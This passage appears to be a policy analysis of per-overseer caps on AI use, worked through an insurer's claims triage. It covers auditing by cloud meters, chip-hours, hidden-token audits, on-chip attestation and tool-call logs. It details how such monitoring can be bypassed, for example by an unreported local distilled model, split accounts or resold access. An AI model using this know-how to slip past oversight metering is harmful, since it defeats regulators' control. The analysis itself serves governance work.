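If the insurer distils its model and runs the student on a metered cloud, the token cap requires almost as many overseers as before, while the FLOP cap requires 77 fewer. If the insurer runs the student on its own computer and doesn't report the tokens, both caps require 105 overseers, the same number as with the program. Each overseer would then be responsible for 476 triages a day instead of 266. The same would happen under a floor that exempted small models.

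If the student disagreed with the large model on 3% of claims, that would be 1,500 disagreements a day. The insurer could find some of them by having the large model repeat 2,500 randomly chosen triages, which should turn up about 75 disagreements for overseers to read. This check would use 5 million tokens a day, the cap's full allowance for four overseers, while an unreported student would use none of the allowance. A firm short of tokens would have a reason to drop the check and keep the student.

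## Checking compliance through cloud meters

An inspector checking the insurer's figures can start with billing records, since companies that sell access to models or rent out AI chips measure what each customer uses. Those records would cover the insurer's large model but not the student model on its office computer, so the inspector also has to work backwards from the claims.

### The audit in order

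The audit starts with a register in which the insurer lists all 200 overseers, the hours each spends on oversight and the systems each is responsible for. The inspector interviews a sample to find any who are overseers in name only.

The insurer then links each overseer to the accounts their systems use. Vendors already let customers divide an account. Ansari surveyed the documentation of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and AWS in May 2026 and notes that Anthropic's customers can set a spending limit for each workspace and that OpenAI has rate limits for each project. If every overseer had a project, each call from their systems would carry that project's key. A triage system that handles all 50,000 daily claims would have to divide them among projects, for instance by region, or its tokens would not count towards any overseer's allowance.

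Next, the vendors send the usage totals for each project straight to the regulator, so the insurer cannot edit them. The inspector compares the totals with the insurer's declaration and then with its payments.

Suppose the insurer declares 225 million new tokens a day, of which its systems read 155 million and write 70 million. Its investigations also reread about 2.4 billion cached tokens. At the prices assumed for the windscreen claim, this costs about $670 a day, or $14,100 for a month of 21 working days. If the insurer's accounts show that it paid AI vendors $20,000 that month, $5,900 is unexplained. At the same mix of tokens, that money would buy another 94 million new tokens a day. The insurer's real use would then be 319 million a day, over its cap of 240 million.

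The gap is a reason to ask questions, but it doesn't prove a breach. The money might have paid for the tool that staff use to draft letters, or the vendor might have raised its prices. A firm on a flat subscription could also use far more than its bill suggests.

To investigate, the inspector picks 300 settled claims at random from the payment ledger. For each one, the insurer must produce either the vendor's record of the call that settled it or the name of the person who judged it. A sample of 300 gives a 95% chance of catching an undeclared system that handles 1% of all settled claims. This check could expose the student model, which would not appear in any vendor's records. The check only works if the rule requires the insurer to store an identifier for the call with each claim.

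### What the provider can see

How much the inspector learns from a provider depends on what the insurer buys. If the insurer pays for a model by the call, the provider's record lists the tokens in each category, including cached and reasoning tokens, along with the account, the time and usually the region that served the request. The provider doesn't know what happened to the output, so a draft that a claims handler rewrote looks the same in the record as a claim denial that went straight to the policyholder.

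If the insurer rents chips and runs an open-weight model on them, the provider sees much less. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) lists the data that compute providers collect, based on interviews and the privacy policies of large and small firms. Providers know which hardware a customer requested and for how many hours, and the paper rates these records as very hard or impossible for the customer to falsify. Providers also track power use and network traffic to maintain their equipment, and some record how busy each chip is. They do not normally keep or inspect the customer's code and data, so they don't know which model is running, how many tokens it has processed or what it decided.

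If the insurer owns the hardware, no cloud provider keeps a record of its use. Heim and colleagues mention a registry for sales of cutting-edge AI chips, which would help to find private data centres but not the student model on the office computer.

### The case for using cloud firms

Governments often rely on companies to check on their own customers. Airlines verify passengers' identities and refuse to board some of them, and banks keep records and investigate suspicious payments. Heim and colleagues argue that compute providers could do the same for AI by protecting the models on their machines from theft, keeping records, verifying what customers say about their work, and cutting off customers who break the rules.

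The main argument for checking compliance through cloud meters is that regulators otherwise depend on AI companies' own reports. Cloud providers have independent evidence and already control access to the machines. Heim and colleagues rate record keeping and account suspension as highly feasible with existing tools. They think providers can also estimate how much computing a customer has used and for what type of work, at least for very large jobs. Providers cannot currently check finer details, such as which data a customer used, without looking at the customer's code or data.

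The record keeper's role is the most useful to the insurer because the audit needs usage totals. A provider could also enforce the cap. Providers already limit how many tokens each customer can use per minute. Ansari reports that Anthropic's published limits range from 30,000 input tokens a minute on the lowest paid tier to as many as 10 million on tier 4. The insurer's cap of 240 million tokens a day averages about 167,000 a minute around the clock, so a provider could impose it by changing a setting. But a provider would not know how much of the allowance the insurer had used elsewhere, so the regulator would have to divide it among the insurer's providers in advance. No provider could judge whether the 200 overseers were overseeing the AI at all.

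Heim and colleagues designed their proposal for developers of the most advanced models, who spend tens to hundreds of millions of dollars on computing. These developers are few enough that a provider could investigate each one closely, but a cap per overseer might apply to thousands of firms like the insurer, which spends about $14,000 a month. The proposal's definition of compute providers also excludes companies that sell ready-made models, though Heim and colleagues note that the same methods could help there. This leaves out the insurer's main vendor, so a rule would have to name model vendors separately.

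Little of this has become law. The US Commerce Department proposed rules in 2024 that would have made cloud companies verify foreign customers and report when those customers trained very large models. The rules drew partly on President Biden's order on AI, since revoked. Ansari applies the idea to inference, because the companies that host training also serve requests to finished models. Checking inference would be harder in practice, because identity checks for training cover a few large customers on long contracts, while inference involves huge numbers of small requests, many sent by software.

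### How well the meters would hold up

Ansari rates all four mechanisms that this audit relies on as currently deployable: token accounting, separate accounting for cached and reasoning tokens, authenticated accounts with request tracing, and rate limiting. This rating means only that a major provider already runs the underlying technology commercially. The paper separately rates how well each mechanism would withstand evasion by several types of adversary. One type is the deployer, who runs a model or builds a service on it. The table gives the ratings against deployers with low, medium and high capability, where high means the resources of a state.

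| Mechanism | Low | Medium | High (state) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token accounting | Inadequate | Partial | Inadequate |
| Cache and reasoning-token accounting | Partial | Partial | Inadequate |
| Account identity and request tracing | Adequate | Partial | Inadequate |
| Rate limiting | Adequate | Partial | Partial |

The paper rates seventeen of its twenty mechanisms inadequate against a state-level deployer, and none adequate. The main reason is that a state can run models on its own machines, where a commercial vendor's meters and filters don't operate. Rate limiting gets a partial rating because even a state would have to use commercial platforms to reach commercial scale.

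The insurer can run a distilled triage model on its own computer, so for a cap per overseer, this weakness applies to ordinary firms as well as states. When the insurer buys a model by the call, however, its position is closer to that of a user, and Ansari rates token accounting as adequate against users at every level of capability. A customer can't change the count on the vendor's server. The meter is therefore reliable for the calls that reach it, but it is hard to know how much work bypasses it.

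These ratings are judgements, and some look odd. For example, token accounting is rated lower against a weak deployer than against a medium one. A second rater independently scored the readiness of seven of the twenty mechanisms, agreeing on five and differing by one step on the other two. That check did not cover the ratings against adversaries.

### Use that drops out of the total

A firm can stay under a limit at each vendor while exceeding it overall. Heim and colleagues think this would be difficult for training. If a threshold is about ten times what current models use, a developer would have to divide the work among more than ten providers to stay below it, and few providers have enough chips. It would be easy for the insurer, whose work needs so little computing that two accounts with different vendors might be enough. Many firms will have several accounts for ordinary commercial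 reasons.

The regulator therefore has to add up usage across vendors, which requires every vendor to use the same identifier for the same company. The total should cover the whole corporate group, so that a subsidiary with no overseers can't process claims for its parent. Banks already trace who ultimately owns a high-risk customer, and Heim and colleagues suggest borrowing that practice.

Resellers make it harder to total an insurer's tokens. If the insurer reaches a model through a company like OpenRouter, the model's developer sees the reseller as its customer. The insurer could also use Anthropic's Claude through Google's cloud, and both companies would have some record of its calls. Ansari notes that Google applies its own logging to some Claude models on its platform, whatever Anthropic's practice is. The regulator would count the same tokens twice if both companies reported them,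 and miss them if each left the reporting to the other. Requiring the company that bills the end customer to report the tokens would avoid both errors.

Processing abroad matters less if the rule applies wherever the chips are. A British insurer that settles British claims on servers in another country is still delegating the same decisions. A rule tied to the chips' location would also be hard to check. Ansari found that vendors' regional records show where a service admitted and routed a request, which doesn't prove where the chip was. Anthropic counts American and global processing against the same rate limits, so a customer who moves between them doesn't get a second quota. But a regulator can't easily compel a foreign vendor with no local business to send it records. Without those records, the regulator would have only the insurer's own accounts and the sample of claims.

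Heim and colleagues worry that customers and providers will move to countries with weaker rules. They suggest an international body like the Financial Action Task Force, which coordinates rules against money laundering. They also discuss making access to advanced chips conditional on joining the scheme, which they admit could hurt the American chip industry. These measures would be excessive for a cap on insurers.

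### Checking the count itself

Customers can't check some of the usage that vendors charge them for. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025) gives the example of a request whose usage record lists 2,624 reasoning tokens. The customer receives, at most, a summary of the reasoning. *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (2025) describes how a vendor could exploit this by inflating the number of hidden tokens without improving the answer, and how an agent service could inflate the number of hidden model calls it makes.

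Researchers have proposed audits that don't require the vendor to publish the reasoning. In *CoIn* (2025), an outside auditor checks the token count against a set of numerical fingerprints, one for each hidden token, linked so that any later change would show. The auditor also compares some of the hidden text's fingerprints with the question and answer to detect padding unrelated to the task. This caught inflated counts in up to 94.7% of cases. But *Token Inflation* (2026) tested three recent auditing methods and found that a dishonest vendor could get past them. It concludes that stronger guarantees would need independent evidence of the computation itself.

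For a cap, inflated counts are a smaller problem than missing ones. A vendor that charges by the token gains by overcounting, which would make the insurer appear to use more AI than it does. The insurer would pay too much and run out of allowance early, so it would have reason to complain. Even if a vendor overcounted everything the insurer's systems write by 20%, the total would rise by 14 million tokens a day, or 6%, which is small compared with the uncertainty in how many tokens each decision takes.

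Undercounting is more likely where the vendor and the customer are the same company or closely linked, because neither loses money from a false record. Heim and colleagues recommend extra outside scrutiny in those cases, including a whistleblower scheme and possibly direct inspections.

### What chip-hours can prove

The cap covers inference, but a firm may also use its rented chips for training, as the insurer did for its student model. Heim and colleagues expect providers to recognise the largest training runs by their size, their steady load on the chips, and their limited traffic with the outside world. In one study they cite, a classifier reached 95% accuracy at distinguishing AI workloads from ten model types, using data from over 3,000 jobs. Distinguishing training from inference is a different task, and the researchers in such studies mostly ran the jobs themselves under standard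 conditions. Heim and colleagues add that even a 5% error rate may be too high if a mistake means reporting an innocent customer to the regulator. At that rate, a provider that classified 2,000 customers' clusters would mislabel 100.

None of this was designed for a customer with eight chips. A simpler rule would count all rented chip time as inference unless the firm can show what it trained. Training the student model took about 9 × 10^18 operations, roughly half of what the insurer's claims work uses in a day. If the insurer said it had used a month of chip time for training, the inspector could ask to see the resulting models.

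Even if an inspector knows that the chips did only inference, the inspector can tell little about the number of tokens from the chips' running time. Suppose the insurer rents eight chips around the clock, or 192 chip-hours a day, and runs a model the size of Kimi K2.6. Epoch AI estimates that a rack of 72 chips produces about 400,000 output tokens per second, with eight input tokens for each output token. That comes to 3.6 million new tokens per second for the rack, or 180 million per chip-hour. The table applies this rate to the insurer's chips, ignoring any loss of efficiency from using fewer of them.

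| What the eight chips did | New tokens per day |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 |
| The insurer's declared work | 225 million |
| Long requests (128,000 tokens of input) at full load | About 12 billion |
| Ordinary requests at full load | About 35 billion |
| Ordinary requests at full load, with a model a tenth the size | Up to 350 billion |

The provider's bill would be the same in every row. The figure for long requests assumes that output falls fortyfold, as in Epoch AI's worldwide estimate, and the last row assumes that throughput is inversely proportional to model size.

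The upper bound can show that a firm complied if it falls below the firm's allowance. At 180 million tokens per chip-hour, the insurer's daily cap of 240 million equals 80 minutes on one chip, or ten minutes on all eight. Any firm that rents chips full-time will have an upper bound far above its cap, so its bill can't show that it complied. The bill can never prove a breach either, because the lower bound is zero. The number of claims the insurer receives limits its decisions much more tightly than the upper bound does. The 35 billion tokens would be enough for 17 million triages a day, but the insurer has only 50,000 claims.

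Better measurements would narrow the range. Chips contain counters that record the instructions they execute, and Heim and colleagues distinguish estimates based on such measurements from those based on hours and rated speed. The insurer's 225 million tokens need about 1.9 × 10^19 operations, including attention. An inspector who knew the model could work out the token count fairly closely from that total. But if the chips were running a model a tenth the size, the same reading would mean about 2.2 billion tokens. The inspector would therefore have to verify which model was running, and providers can't normally see that.

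### How much inference a cloud rule would reach

Not all of the largest AI developers rent their chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the computing power five of them used at the end of 2025 in H100 equivalents (the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same peak speed).

| Developer | Median estimate | 90% interval | Main source of chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million | Rented |
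| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million | Rented |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million | Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million | SpaceX |

These are estimates because developers rarely disclose which chips they have. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) often relies on electricity capacity or spending instead. The figures for Google and Meta are the most uncertain, since their laboratories share chips with the rest of the company. Much of Google's computing goes to outside customers or other internal uses.

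OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their chips and together account for about 48% of the five developers' total, so a rule that applied only to companies renting out chips would cover roughly half of that total. The regulator would also learn very little about the insurer, because Microsoft or Amazon would see OpenAI as the customer, and processing the insurer's claims would be a tiny part of OpenAI's load.

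If the rule covered companies that sell models by the call, it would apply to the insurer's use whether the vendor owned its chips or rented them. It would still miss much of the world's inference. Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips made up about 40% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI's count of them suggests a world total of very roughly 21 to 26 million H100 equivalents. The five developers would then use about a quarter of that total. Not all of that quarter is inference, since OpenAI divided its computing roughly evenly between research and serving users in 2025. The remaining three quarters include the other AI systems that large technology companies run for themselves, and the chips that other firms rent or own. No published figure shows how much of this is inference, or how much of the inference is used to make decisions.

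The developers' own staff also use their models heavily. No outside vendor bills Anthropic for its research agents, for example, so the company would have to report that use itself, though it probably delegates more work per person than almost any insurer.

### Privacy and metering on the chip

The first four steps of the audit need only token totals, which reveal little about policyholders. The regulator could receive one number per project per day. Reading the content of calls would be much more intrusive, because claims contain medical histories and bank details. Ansari considers monitoring individual requests closer to communications surveillance than to financial reporting, and thinks it is unresolved whether existing privacy law would allow it in the detail that enforcement needs. Even daily totals could show when a named overseer was on holiday, so the regulator would have to restrict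 access to them.

The insurer should keep the evidence for individual claims, so that inspectors could read the 300 sampled files at its office without any vendor sending personal data to the regulator. Vendors also don't store this evidence for long. OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default, and approved customers can have their content excluded from them. Google keeps some logs for 60 or 90 days.

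Sending data across borders adds legal problems. European judges have twice struck down arrangements for sending personal data to the United States. Heim and colleagues suggest that American providers could report on European customers to those customers' own governments. Under a cap that worked this way, the provider would send the British insurer's totals directly to a British regulator, even if the chips were in Virginia.

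Meters built into chips could reduce what the inspector has to take on trust. The most ambitious version is Aguirre's proposed licences, which would stop a chip when its permitted inference ran out. A less drastic option is a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a chip that can sign a statement about the software running inside it without revealing the data. Nvidia's H100 already has one. A firm could use it to prove that its rented chips ran a particular model and produced a particular number of tokens, which would remove most of the uncertainty in the chip-hour calculation.

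The technology is not ready for this use. Ansari rates signed evidence of this kind as two to three years away for inference in general, and found that none of the four vendors offered it through its normal model service. Certificates attached to each output are perhaps five to ten years away. Mathematical proofs that a given model produced a given answer exist for small models, but for the largest ones they would take far too much computing to be commercially usable. Even a perfect meter on data-centre chips would miss inference run on an office graphics card, unless consumer hardware had a meter too.

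### Counting actions instead

The inspector could instead count what the AI does, using the log of its tool calls. Suppose the investigating agent has five tools, which open a file, look up repair prices, pay a claim, refuse a claim, and pass a claim to a person. Only paying and refusing commit the insurer to anything. If each of the 5,000 daily investigations makes 20 tool calls, the log has 100,000 entries, but at most 5,000 are decisions. The inspector can count these without knowing how many tokens an investigation takes.

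Some vendors already protect parts of this record against tampering. Anthropic cryptographically signs the model's reasoning, and Google signs both reasoning and tool calls. Ansari rates this mechanism as adequate against deployers of low and medium capability and partial against states, the strongest rating of any of the twenty. But the signatures let the vendor recognise its own model's work when the customer sends it back, and an outside inspector would need the vendor's help to verify them. OpenAI checks that tool calls have the right format but doesn't sign them, and AWS keeps logs without signing individual calls.

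Tool-call logs also have gaps. The triage model may output "pay" as text that the payment system reads, which leaves no tool call to count. A single call could also settle a list of 500 claims. The vendor's log shows only which actions the model requested, since the insurer's software carries them out and may block them. Like the token meter, the log omits the student model and the program that pays claims by fixed rules.

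The insurer's payment ledger and its file of refusal letters cover all of these. If they show 50,000 outcomes in a day and the insurer can name who judged each of 4,000, then AI or ordinary software decided the other 46,000, an average of 230 per overseer. The rule would have to specify which software counts, but the inspector would not need to convert token counts into decisions. The inspector could use the sample of 300 claims to check whether the names are right.

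A ledger like this suits an insurer because an insurer's decisions end in payments and letters. A hospital, a recruitment agency and a software company would each need their own definition of an outcome, and inspectors would have to learn how each type of record works. The ledger also relies on the insurer to report truthfully who judged each claim, so the inspector would need the log of which files each handler opened to catch claims approved without being read.
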